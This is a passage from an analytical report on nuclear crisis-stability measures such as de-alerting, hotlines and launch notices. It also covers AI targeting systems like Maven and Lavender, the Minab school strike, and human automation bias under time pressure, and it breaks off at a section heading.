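The UN General Assembly has repeatedly asked nuclear states to make their forces less ready, including in resolutions on operational readiness in 2007, 2008 and 2010. India's resolution on reducing nuclear danger, which calls for de-alerting and detargeting, passed in 2024 by 124 votes to 50 with 11 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024*. The resolutions are not binding, and most of the countries that voted for the 2024 resolution have no nuclear weapons.

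Alert levels have not fallen. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads were on high alert in January 2026, nearly all of them Russian or American. In 2012 the American and Russian total was about 1,800. Bombers are still an exception. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that American bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons, although about 300 warheads are at their bases.

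China and India may be giving up the arrangements that slow a nuclear launch. Kristensen and Korda think China may have deployed up to 34 warheads with its forces, and both countries may occasionally have some warheads on high alert. China is also building an early-warning system. In 2012, Kristensen and McKinzie warned that large alert forces could push a smaller nuclear power to put its own weapons on alert. China's motives are hard to know, but it kept its warheads apart from its missiles for decades while the United States and Russia kept theirs ready to fire.

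AFP's *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn* reported that the director of the Stockholm institute that publishes the 2026 estimates described a wider trend of states moving warheads from storage onto missiles and aircraft. This became easier in February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired. Russia could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60% and arm its bombers in hours or days, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* reported that the US Air Force is ready, if ordered, to put more warheads on its Minuteman IIIs and make all its B-52s nuclear-capable again. More warheads on each missile would make the missiles more tempting targets, the hard case in the example above.

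The Pentagon is drafting new guidance that would put less weight on destroying enemy nuclear forces before they can be used, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). This could affect alert levels, because a force without that task has much less need to launch within minutes. But the guidance would also put more emphasis on limited nuclear strikes in regional wars, and commanders may want the weapons for those strikes ready quickly.

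## Hotlines, launch notices and rules for incidents

De-alerting makes a missile slower to launch. Governments have also agreed on measures that do not slow any weapon but give leaders a reason to wait and someone to ask. Rivals accept such measures because they share an interest in avoiding unintended war. According to CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), the United States and the Soviet Union both recognised that war was possible, but wanted any war to start by deliberate decision, not through accident or misunderstanding.

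| Agreement | What a government or unit sends, and when | Who receives it | What decision it can postpone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Written messages, at any time in an emergency | The other head of government | Responding to a move that leaders may have misread |
| Accident agreement, 1971 | Immediate notice of an unexplained nuclear incident or unidentified objects on warning screens | The other government, by hotline if urgent | Treating an accident as an attack |
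| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Signals during manoeuvres; three to five days' notice of dangerous activities; complaints afterwards | Nearby ships and aircraft; naval attachés | A captain's decision to open fire |
| Launch notification agreement, 1988 | Date, launch area and impact area, at least 24 hours ahead | The other side's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center | Responding to a missile test as if it were an attack |
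| Dangerous military activities agreement, 1989 | A radio call or visual signal, as soon as a unit sees a problem | The nearest commander on the other side | Shooting at troops or aircraft that have strayed |
| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Notice before missile and space launches, with no fixed minimum | All member states, through Austria | Responding to a test or a space launch as if it were an attack |

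### Letters in the Cuban missile crisis

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, leaders' messages sometimes took most of a day to arrive. On 26 October Nikita Khrushchev sent John F. Kennedy a long letter suggesting a way out. The American embassy in Moscow received it at 9.42 a.m. Washington time, but the last part did not reach the State Department until about 9 p.m. By the next morning Moscow radio was broadcasting a second letter with harsher terms, and Kennedy's advisers had to guess which one reflected Soviet policy. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles and had his reply broadcast by radio to save time.

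Both governments had proposed better communications earlier that year, but only as part of sweeping disarmament plans. After the crisis they dealt with the idea separately and signed a hotline agreement in June 1963. In a statement that day, Kennedy (1963) justified the hotline by pointing to "this age of fast-moving events".

The *Memorandum of Understanding … Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) set up a telegraph cable from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Each government wrote in its own language and supplied the other with four sets of teleprinters for reading it. Each also promised to deliver messages promptly to its leader. The link carried text rather than speech, which gave leaders time to read messages with their advisers and made interpreters' mistakes less likely.

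The hotline speeds up messages so that leaders can take more time over their decisions. In the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty, and Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft from a carrier to investigate. Soviet commanders could have thought the aircraft were joining the war. Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, where the aircraft were going and why.

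The hotline is much less useful once missiles seem to be in the air. In 1967, Kosygin waited about an hour for a reply to his first message, whereas an American president under missile attack might have seven minutes to decide. The *Agreement … to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984) added facsimile machines, which sent pages much faster. But staff still have to find the other leader, who then has to work out what happened and decide what to say.

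### Telling a test from an attack

The 1971 accident agreement required each government to tell the other at once about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. The owner of the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. According to PNND, a network of parliamentarians for nuclear disarmament, the duty to notify extended to unidentified objects on early-warning systems, so a government that detected such objects was supposed to tell the government it suspected of causing the alert. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the two governments would use the hotline for situations "requiring prompt clarification".

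This rule is sensible for a mysterious explosion, which leaders could discuss for hours, but it helps less with a false alarm. American officers dismissed the false alarm of November 1979 after about six minutes, before Moscow could have answered a message.

Advance notice avoids this problem because the other side already has the information when an alarm sounds. The 1971 agreement required notice only of missiles that would fly beyond the launching country's territory towards the other party. The 1988 agreement required it for every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, in any direction. As with ground exercises, requiring notice makes an unannounced launch stronger evidence of an attack. An aggressor could send a false notice, but a notice for one missile and one impact area would not explain a hundred missiles.

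The 24-hour notice does not slow a wartime launch. It also puts almost no burden on the armed forces in peacetime, since crews plan tests months ahead.

The notices go through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in the two capitals. Gottemoeller and Zhukov report in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (2023) that staff test the line with human contact every two hours and can also send messages that no treaty requires. Gottemoeller and Zhukov believe the centres have proved their worth, but admit that their contribution is hard to measure. A notice is useless if the office that receives it doesn't pass it on, as happened with Norway's notice before the 1995 rocket alarm.

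The Hague Code of Conduct extended launch notices to more than a hundred countries, but it is voluntary and China has not joined. Russia stopped sending its notices in 2008, complaining that the United States and others were not sending theirs. Arab News reported in 2010 that the United States had promised to announce its space launches and most of its long-range missile launches, and that diplomats expected Russia to resume its notices. Each country could easily withhold notices to pressure the other, because doing so did it no military harm.

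### Rules for playing chicken

For much of the 1960s, American and Soviet warships harassed each other by cutting across each other's paths, bumping hulls and aiming their guns, while pilots flew mock attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making close passes at the carrier Essex crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. McKinney (2019), in *Book Reviews*, suggests that Soviet leaders welcomed talks because they feared an inexperienced young officer might start a confrontation between the superpowers.

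The Incidents at Sea Agreement required ships to stay well clear of each other and to keep out of the way of carriers launching aircraft. Ships following the other navy's vessels had to avoid "embarrassing or endangering" them, according to the text quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. Captains had to use agreed signals when manoeuvring near each other, and could not shine searchlights at the other ship's bridge.

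The ban on simulated attacks did the most to protect commanders' time to decide. A practice bombing run looks like a real one until the last few seconds, and an aircraft flying at 500 knots covers ten kilometres in under 40 seconds. A captain who waits to see whether the pilot is bluffing may lose the ship. If pilots normally obey the ban, the captain rarely has to choose between waiting and firing. Researchers have since proposed a similar agreement for encounters between autonomous systems.

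The Soviet negotiators also wanted fixed minimum distances, but the US Navy refused and still prefers general rules of good conduct. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*, this disagreement was still unresolved 45 years later. In February 2017 a Russian attack aircraft flew within 200 yards of the destroyer Porter at more than 500 knots. The article suggests that fixed distances would remove some doubt about a pilot's intentions, and that cameras and radar now make violations easy to document. This seems right for aircraft, although a published distance might encourage pilots to fly right up to it.

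American and Soviet naval officers met every year to review the incidents. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, describes how the American admiral at the first review, in 1973, told his delegation not to collect secrets, to listen as much as they talked and to admit that the Russians could be right. Complaints between meetings went through naval attachés, which kept them away from diplomats who might have used them for political advantage.

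The reviews also continued when relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States counted eight violations against one of its ships in the Barents Sea. The navy considered postponing that year's review, but a Pentagon lawyer objected that it was the proper place to complain, according to Winkler (2022) in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*. The delegation went to Moscow but declined the usual lavish entertainment outside the capital.

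### Did the agreement cause the drop?

Incidents fell from about 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement, according to figures from the retired admiral Eric McVadon cited in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012). If incidents were independent of one another, a yearly count of 100 would typically vary by about ten, so chance is a poor explanation for the drop.

Other changes may explain part of the early drop. The two governments signed the agreement at the high point of détente, when both wanted better relations. *Cold War at sea*, Winkler's dissertation, describes several quiet years before new American policies brought the fleets into closer contact again. New international collision rules probably played little part, since they took effect only in 1977. According to Rush's review of his later book, Winkler also credits the professionalism of sailors and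 aircrew, but that can't easily explain a sudden change unless their professionalism rose sharply in 1972.

The record is also one-sided. McKinney points out that Winkler interviewed or wrote to nearly every important American but used almost no Russian sources. Soviet officers may have counted different incidents and blamed the Americans for them. Zhang is more sceptical, arguing in *Beyond Competition* that the agreement only changed the form of the confrontation.

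The responses to particular complaints are better evidence. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1983 that when a pattern of Soviet harassment came up at a review, "those practices stopped". He added that American pilots had changed, after Soviet complaints, how they approached Soviet bombers. Later that year, Soviet ships interfered with the search for a South Korean airliner that a Soviet fighter had shot down. The United States protested under the agreement, and the harassment ended. Détente is unlikely to explain this, because relations were worse than they had been for years.

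The navies also had no serious incident during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, though nearly 150 of their warships were in the eastern Mediterranean. But in February 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships off Crimea. The Americans were in waters that the Soviet Union claimed, and the agreement covered only the high seas.

The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities extended the same approach to land and disputed borders. It covered units that entered the other side's territory by mistake, lasers that could injure people, interference with command networks, and operations in areas both sides had marked for special caution. It gave local commanders radio frequencies and signals for resolving problems before anyone fired. Military officers led the negotiations for the first time, according to *Reducing the Risk of Dangerous Military Activities*.

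### Why governments agreed so easily

None of these measures reduced weapons or military readiness, so generals had little reason to resist them. Most needed no inspectors, and a government could stop cooperating at any time without having to rebuild anything. Krepon, McCoy and Rudolph (1993), in *A Handbook of Confidence-Building Measures for Regional Security*, argue that such steps are easier to negotiate than formal arms control and can begin with modest political effort. The naval agreement took two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to practical talks between naval staffs, away from political attention.

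The Soviet navy gained some prestige as well. Its admirals met their US counterparts as equals every year, which the Soviet army's generals could not do. This may be one reason the admirals worked so hard to preserve the agreement after 1983.

But even a small cost can stop a measure that neither government badly wants. In June 2000 Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to open a centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would sit together and share data from their early-warning systems. If a Russian radar showed a missile, the officers could immediately check whether American satellites had seen a launch. This is the independent second sensor that makes waiting worthwhile, although in a crisis each side might doubt the other's data. A temporary centre in Colorado had already worked over the New Year of 2000, when both governments worried that a computer date bug would cause false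 alarms. The Moscow centre never opened, because officials could not agree on who would pay taxes on the equipment or be liable for damage, and relations then got worse.

### Nobody picks up

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island, where China held its crew for eleven days. Although the two presidents had had a hotline since 1998, American officials spent the first hours after the collision trying to reach someone in Beijing who would talk to them.

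The United States and China added a line between their defence ministries in 2008, but this did not ensure that they would talk during a crisis. China cancelled several sets of military talks after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China refused a request from Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, for a call with his Chinese counterpart.

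Chinese leaders sometimes have reasons not to answer. An officer may not be allowed to speak until the party leadership has chosen a position, and refusing a call is an easy way to show anger. Chinese officials have also compared crisis lines to seat belts for a speeding driver, meaning that the lines let American forces take more risks near China's coast. Schelling's comparison with a canoe rests on the same idea.

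If a country often ignores hotline calls, its silence also becomes hard to interpret. Suppose American leaders think there is a 1% chance that China is preparing an attack, and assume that China would certainly ignore their calls if it were preparing one. If China ignores only 5% of calls in other crises, an unanswered call should raise their estimate to about 17%. If it ignores 80% of them, the estimate should stay close to 1%, and the Americans learn almost nothing from calling.

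Pedrozo, who had worked on the negotiations for the 1998 maritime talks between the United States and China, opposed giving China its own incidents-at-sea agreement. He observed that fishing boats, cargo ships and civilian agencies did most of the harassing, and that a deal between navies would not cover them. China and the United States have since adopted a non-binding code for unplanned encounters at sea.

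### Which channels are open in 2026

Launch notices have survived best. Sergei Karakayev, who commands Russia's land-based strategic missiles, said in December 2024 that Russia and the United States still gave each other at least 24 hours' warning of launches, as The Jerusalem Post reported. The 1988 agreement is separate from New START, so it did not lapse when that treaty expired in February 2026. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation*, published three months later, calls such notices one of the most important tools for reducing nuclear risk, because more countries and companies are launching missiles and rockets. China and Russia extended a similar agreement by ten years in December 2020, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *De-alerting or Measures for Maximizing Decision Time*. The Hague Code also remains in place.

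The Incidents at Sea Agreement is still in force, but its annual reviews may have stopped. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) records a meeting in May 2021, and the navies do not appear to have held another since Russia invaded Ukraine. Eleven other NATO members signed similar agreements with the Soviet Union, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. The 1989 agreement also has no end date, though evidence that commanders still use it is hard to find.

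The Kremlin said in November 2024 that its secure line to the White House existed but was not in use. Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin spoke by phone several times in 2025. American and Chinese officers have resumed their maritime safety talks, and in November 2025 the two countries' defence ministers agreed to set up more military communication channels.

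## How AI shortens command and targeting

Hotlines and launch notices give leaders more time to decide, but armed forces have been buying software to decide faster, so that they can act before an enemy does. In March 2026, less than two weeks into the American war with Iran, the admiral in command praised AI tools that let leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

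The best-documented of these tools is the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that the software company Palantir runs for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone video with AI. The system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, puts the current number at roughly 80,000, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

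### From sensor to strike

A strike goes through about eight steps. Maven speeds up most of them, but people still make the main choices.

| Step | What Maven does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Puts satellite, drone, radar and intercepted data on one map | Decide what to watch |
| Detect | Draws a box around possible targets in images and video | Check the labels |
| Identify | Summarises documents and finds patterns across many detections | Decide what the object is and who is using it |
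| Match a weapon | Ranks aircraft and missiles by time, distance and fuel | Choose one |
| Review legality | Nothing that CSIS describes | Judge whether the target is lawful |
| Approve | Passes on the order | Accept or reject the strike |
| Fire | Very little, since a missile flies no faster than before | Launch the weapon |
| Assess | Reads damage reports and drafts a new target list within minutes | Decide what to hit next |

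Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in 2026 that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. In 2024 the Maven system at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. If software did all the gathering, a job that once took 100 minutes would take three, so targeting could become about 33 times faster without leaving analysts less time for judgement.

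Any larger gain has to cut the time analysts spend thinking. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* quotes an unnamed official who said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If those gains multiply, the 100-minute job takes two minutes, less than the analyst used to spend on analysis alone. Cukor's percentages are surely rough, but CSIS's claim that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" is much easier to believe for the first thirtyfold gain than for anything beyond it.

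Software helps most with detection because there are too many images for people to look at. In 2022 the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar said that an analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of its pictures. The software also makes more mistakes than people, or did until recently. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. CSIS reports dramatic improvement since then but gives no newer accuracy figures.

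A correct detection can still lead to a wrong attack. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn* that the Maven software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A passenger named Barakat lost his right arm, and two of his friends died. He said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press, which the US military disputes. If he is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle that people would otherwise have missed, and people then misjudged who was in it.

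Matching a weapon to a target used to mean moving information by hand between eight or nine systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer. An officer can now do it by clicking on a map. Accounts differ on how much the language model, Anthropic's Claude, contributed. Klare writes that commanders can use it to generate lists of targets ranked by importance. Albergotti writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) that it mainly scans and summarises documents. The Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using Claude within six months after Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

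Legal review and approval are the steps that depend most on people, so work piles up there. If the earlier steps run ten times faster and the number of lawyers and commanders stays the same, either a queue forms or each target gets a tenth of the attention.

### How many minutes per target

The best-known measurement of Maven's effect comes from exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, about 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That is about a hundredfold gain per person, but it was measured in exercises, where mistakes don't kill anyone.

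A commander can use a gain like this to assign fewer people, strike sooner, strike more targets or spend longer on each one. The exercises showed that fewer people could do the work. In Iran, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before, according to CSIS.

Maven probably explains only part of the first day's pace. Albergotti's sources say that fixed sites such as military bases came from a list that American staff had compiled over decades. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, so the pace after the first day was only about 320 a day. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the admiral in command had told Washington by July that the list was mostly exhausted. The first-day figure is good evidence that the United States could work through an existing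 list very quickly, but weaker evidence that it could find new targets at that speed.

A thousand strikes a day averages one every 86 seconds, but each review could have lasted much longer if reviewers worked in parallel. Twenty reviewers on duty around the clock, which would take about 60 people working in shifts, would together have 28,800 minutes a day.

| Targets per day | One strike every | Reviewer time per target |
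|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 minutes | 4.8 hours |
| 342 (the average over 38 days in Iran) | 4 minutes | 84 minutes |
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 28.8 minutes |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | 5.8 minutes |

The figure of 20 reviewers is an illustration. The real number in the Iran campaign is not public, so nobody outside the military can say how long reviewers spent on each target.

Several people may have to share the 29 minutes, which would otherwise seem enough to catch an obvious mistake. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander all review every target, each has just under ten minutes per target at 1,000 targets a day and just under two at 5,000. Strikes also come in waves, so reviewers have less time per target in the busiest hours. But they can start early on a prepared list. Albergotti's sources describe a human check in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and 48 hours would double the time available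 for the first day's targets.

A military could also add reviewers. Giving each of 5,000 targets 28.8 minutes of review would take 100 people on duty instead of 20, which would cost little compared with 5,000 strikes. So a shortage of review time is partly a choice about staffing. Even with enough staff, a reviewer's signature may not amount to control, as witnesses told Congress in September 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

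### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers have reported the shortest review times on record. Yuval Abraham described two Israeli targeting systems in investigations for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call. The first investigation, *"A mass assassination factory"* (2023), covered the Gospel, which recommends buildings to attack. It quoted Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, as saying that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. During the May 2021 war, he said, an AI system produced 100 in a day, and Israel attacked half of them.

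The second investigation, *"Lavender"* (2024), relied on six intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war that began in October 2023. They described software that rated how likely people were to belong to an armed group and marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers said an earlier check of a sample had found that about 10% of the names were wrong. If the sample was typical, roughly 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on the list.

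This officer said he handled dozens of names a day. At 20 seconds each, even 90 names would have taken him only half an hour, and he could have approved a thousand in less than six hours. Lack of time therefore can't fully explain why the checks were so short. His superiors seem to have thought each check was worth about 20 seconds, although the officers also described constant pressure to supply more targets.

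The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, since an army can require an independent examination while its officers spend 20 seconds on it. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and Israel has not released the records that would settle the matter.

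### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported that the strike killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Some other counts are higher.

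The mistake that led to the strike was years old. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military base. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence separated the school from the base by 2016, and that satellite images showed a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps the military develop targets, still labelled the building as military when it passed the target to Central Command. An analyst had noticed the changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system with no link to the main intelligence database, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Erfan (2026) retells in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) complained that the military had kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target.

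Early reports mostly cleared AI of blame. Albergotti's sources said in March that people had made the error and that software might have prevented it by comparing old and new satellite images and detecting the new walls. Reviewers would normally have asked for such a comparison only if something already looked wrong.

Bloomberg's reporting in September made that account harder to accept. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that Maven had recommended the site as a target for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Some had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, but it did not. The software had also cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, but it later added tools to Maven for re-examining old intelligence.

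This evidence only partly supports Erfan's headline. The investigators blamed the old intelligence and deep staff cuts as well as reliance on AI. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site.

It is still unclear whether anyone saw a warning. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officials had ignored repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence. Those alerts appeared in the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets. If CNN's and Bloomberg's sources are both right, the warning may have been in one program while the staff finishing the list were relying on another. O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November. It is also not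 known how long anyone looked at this target, or whether the United States would have struck it that day without Maven's recommendation.

More time would have helped only if a reviewer had used it to look at new evidence, such as a recent satellite photograph, which could have exposed the mistake in seconds. Rereading the old database entry for half an hour would have reinforced the mistake, just as a second warning sensor repeats the first one's error when it shares the same faults. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up this type of error if it simply copies what the military already does.

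### Before and after Maven in Somalia

A single disaster can't show whether AI raises or lowers civilian harm in general. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, looked for a pattern by comparing alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after American forces introduced Maven's image recognition there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports the comparison.

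| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The additional strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The rise from one strike in seven to one in five could easily be due to chance, which would produce a gap of that size roughly one time in four with so few strikes.

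The number of strikes rose, but Maven may not be the reason. Shortly before it arrived, Donald Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration loosened that rule and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Either change could have produced more strikes and more deaths without any new software. Comparing Somalia with a country where the rules changed but Maven did not arrive would help separate the causes. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Airwars could not even compare strikes with and without it.

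Shabibi, who wrote up the study, concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced civilian harm. The data support this cautious claim and count against the argument that faster targeting is automatically more precise, but they don't show that Maven caused the deaths. Palantir says its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

### When both sides are fast

In Somalia, Gaza and Iran, the side with the targeting software could choose how fast to strike, because its enemy could not strike back nearly as fast. Two equally fast opponents would pressure each other to act quickly. Altmann and Sauer argued in 2017 that this danger would be greatest between autonomous weapons at close range.

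In a hypothetical crisis, two fleets of armed drones are watching each other. The fleet that fires first might destroy most of the other, so each government has programmed its drones to respond within seconds to signs of an attack. One drone's software misclassifies a glint of sunlight as the flame of a missile. The drone fires, and the other fleet responds to what is now a real attack. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had minutes to doubt a missile warning caused by a similar reflection, but nobody would have that time here. The two governments also couldn't find the problem beforehand by testing their systems together, because each would need the other's secret software.

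People often call this a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped drive American share prices down by several per cent within minutes. Prices recovered most of the loss within the hour, and the exchanges later cancelled thousands of the strangest trades, but a missile strike can't be undone.

The main objection is that weapons take time to travel, however fast the software is. Suppose two countries exchange missiles that take 10 minutes to arrive, and each government needs 20 minutes to decide on a reply. That allows two strikes an hour. If software decides instantly, there are six, but leaders still have 10 minutes between strikes to call a halt. Software makes a much larger difference for drones that can hit each other within 10 seconds. People who need five minutes to decide could manage about 12 strikes an hour, while software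 could manage 360. The objection therefore holds for long-range missiles but not for forces facing each other across a strait or a front line.

It also assumes that each side waits for the enemy's weapons to land. A system that responds to a detected launch (known as launch on warning), a radar signal or a sudden movement doesn't wait. Two such systems could fire everything they control while the first missile was still climbing. Leaders would then have a few minutes of flight time, in which they could call back their bombers but not their ballistic missiles.

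## How time pressure affects human and machine decisions

Proposals to slow AI-enabled targeting assume that people decide better when they have more time. This must be true at the extreme, since nobody can judge a target in a tenth of a second, but it is less obvious for the delays a military might accept. The cleanest test would give similar people the same problem, vary only the time they have, and count their mistakes. The best-known experiments on military AI advice come close, but they all vary something besides time.

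### Friend or foe in seven seconds

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Participants had to identify an aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They had 10 or 7 seconds, and the pictures hid some features partly or completely. In most rounds, a supposed teammate, either an AI program or a human analyst, then recommended an answer. The researchers made some recommendations wrong at random. Participants could keep their first answer or switch.

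People switched 23% of the time, and about 3 percentage points more often in the five harder rounds than in the five easier ones. This fits the idea that hurried people lean on advice. But the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft, which is a sensible reason to take advice, so the experiment can't show how much of the rise came from time pressure. The rise was about as large when the advice came from a human, so the pressure did not make people trust machines in particular.

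Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, even though those rounds had no time limit and showed the whole aircraft. Some probably rushed, as people do in online surveys, but most seem to have been limited more by skill or effort than by time.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, and the comparison group got 52%. When the AI gave wrong advice in an easier round, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

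The cadets and the public had the same time limit, so something else must explain why the cadets' error rate was half the public's. Kahn and colleagues think it was probably military training, including West Point's courses on AI, but they can't prove it. The cadets were also volunteers from a single course, and they took the test three years after the public did, when chatbots had made AI familiar.

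The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make too little trust in the AI a bigger problem than too much. That figure is probably too high. The researchers counted 516 trials for the cadets, which is about the total number of easier rounds in which cadets got AI advice. The count therefore seems to include trials in which cadets already had the right answer and no reason to switch.

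More accurate software may make reviewers worse at checking it. A 2016 review of earlier experiments, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when the software was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen a thousand correct recommendations has little reason to check the next one closely, even when she has plenty of time.

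### A minute to decide, in 2003

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile, apparently heading for the battery. The aircraft's friend-or-foe signal had probably failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

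A British board of inquiry found that crews like this one had learned to react quickly and trust the system. It also found that the computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were much too broad for the few threats Iraq posed. The battery had poor communications with the rest of the air-defence network, which had a fuller picture of the airspace. The board concluded that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

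Waiting would therefore have helped because the evidence was about to change, not because the crew needed to think harder about the symbol on the screen. But if the symbol had represented a real missile, waiting could have killed them, so a rule requiring Patriot crews to pause would be hard to defend unless someone else could protect them while they waited. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile.

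The opposite mistake occurred 15 years earlier, in July 1988, when the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own judgment instead. Stress can make people ignore a machine as well as obey it, so slowing them down won't always make them more likely to doubt its advice.

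### Fifteen minutes as president

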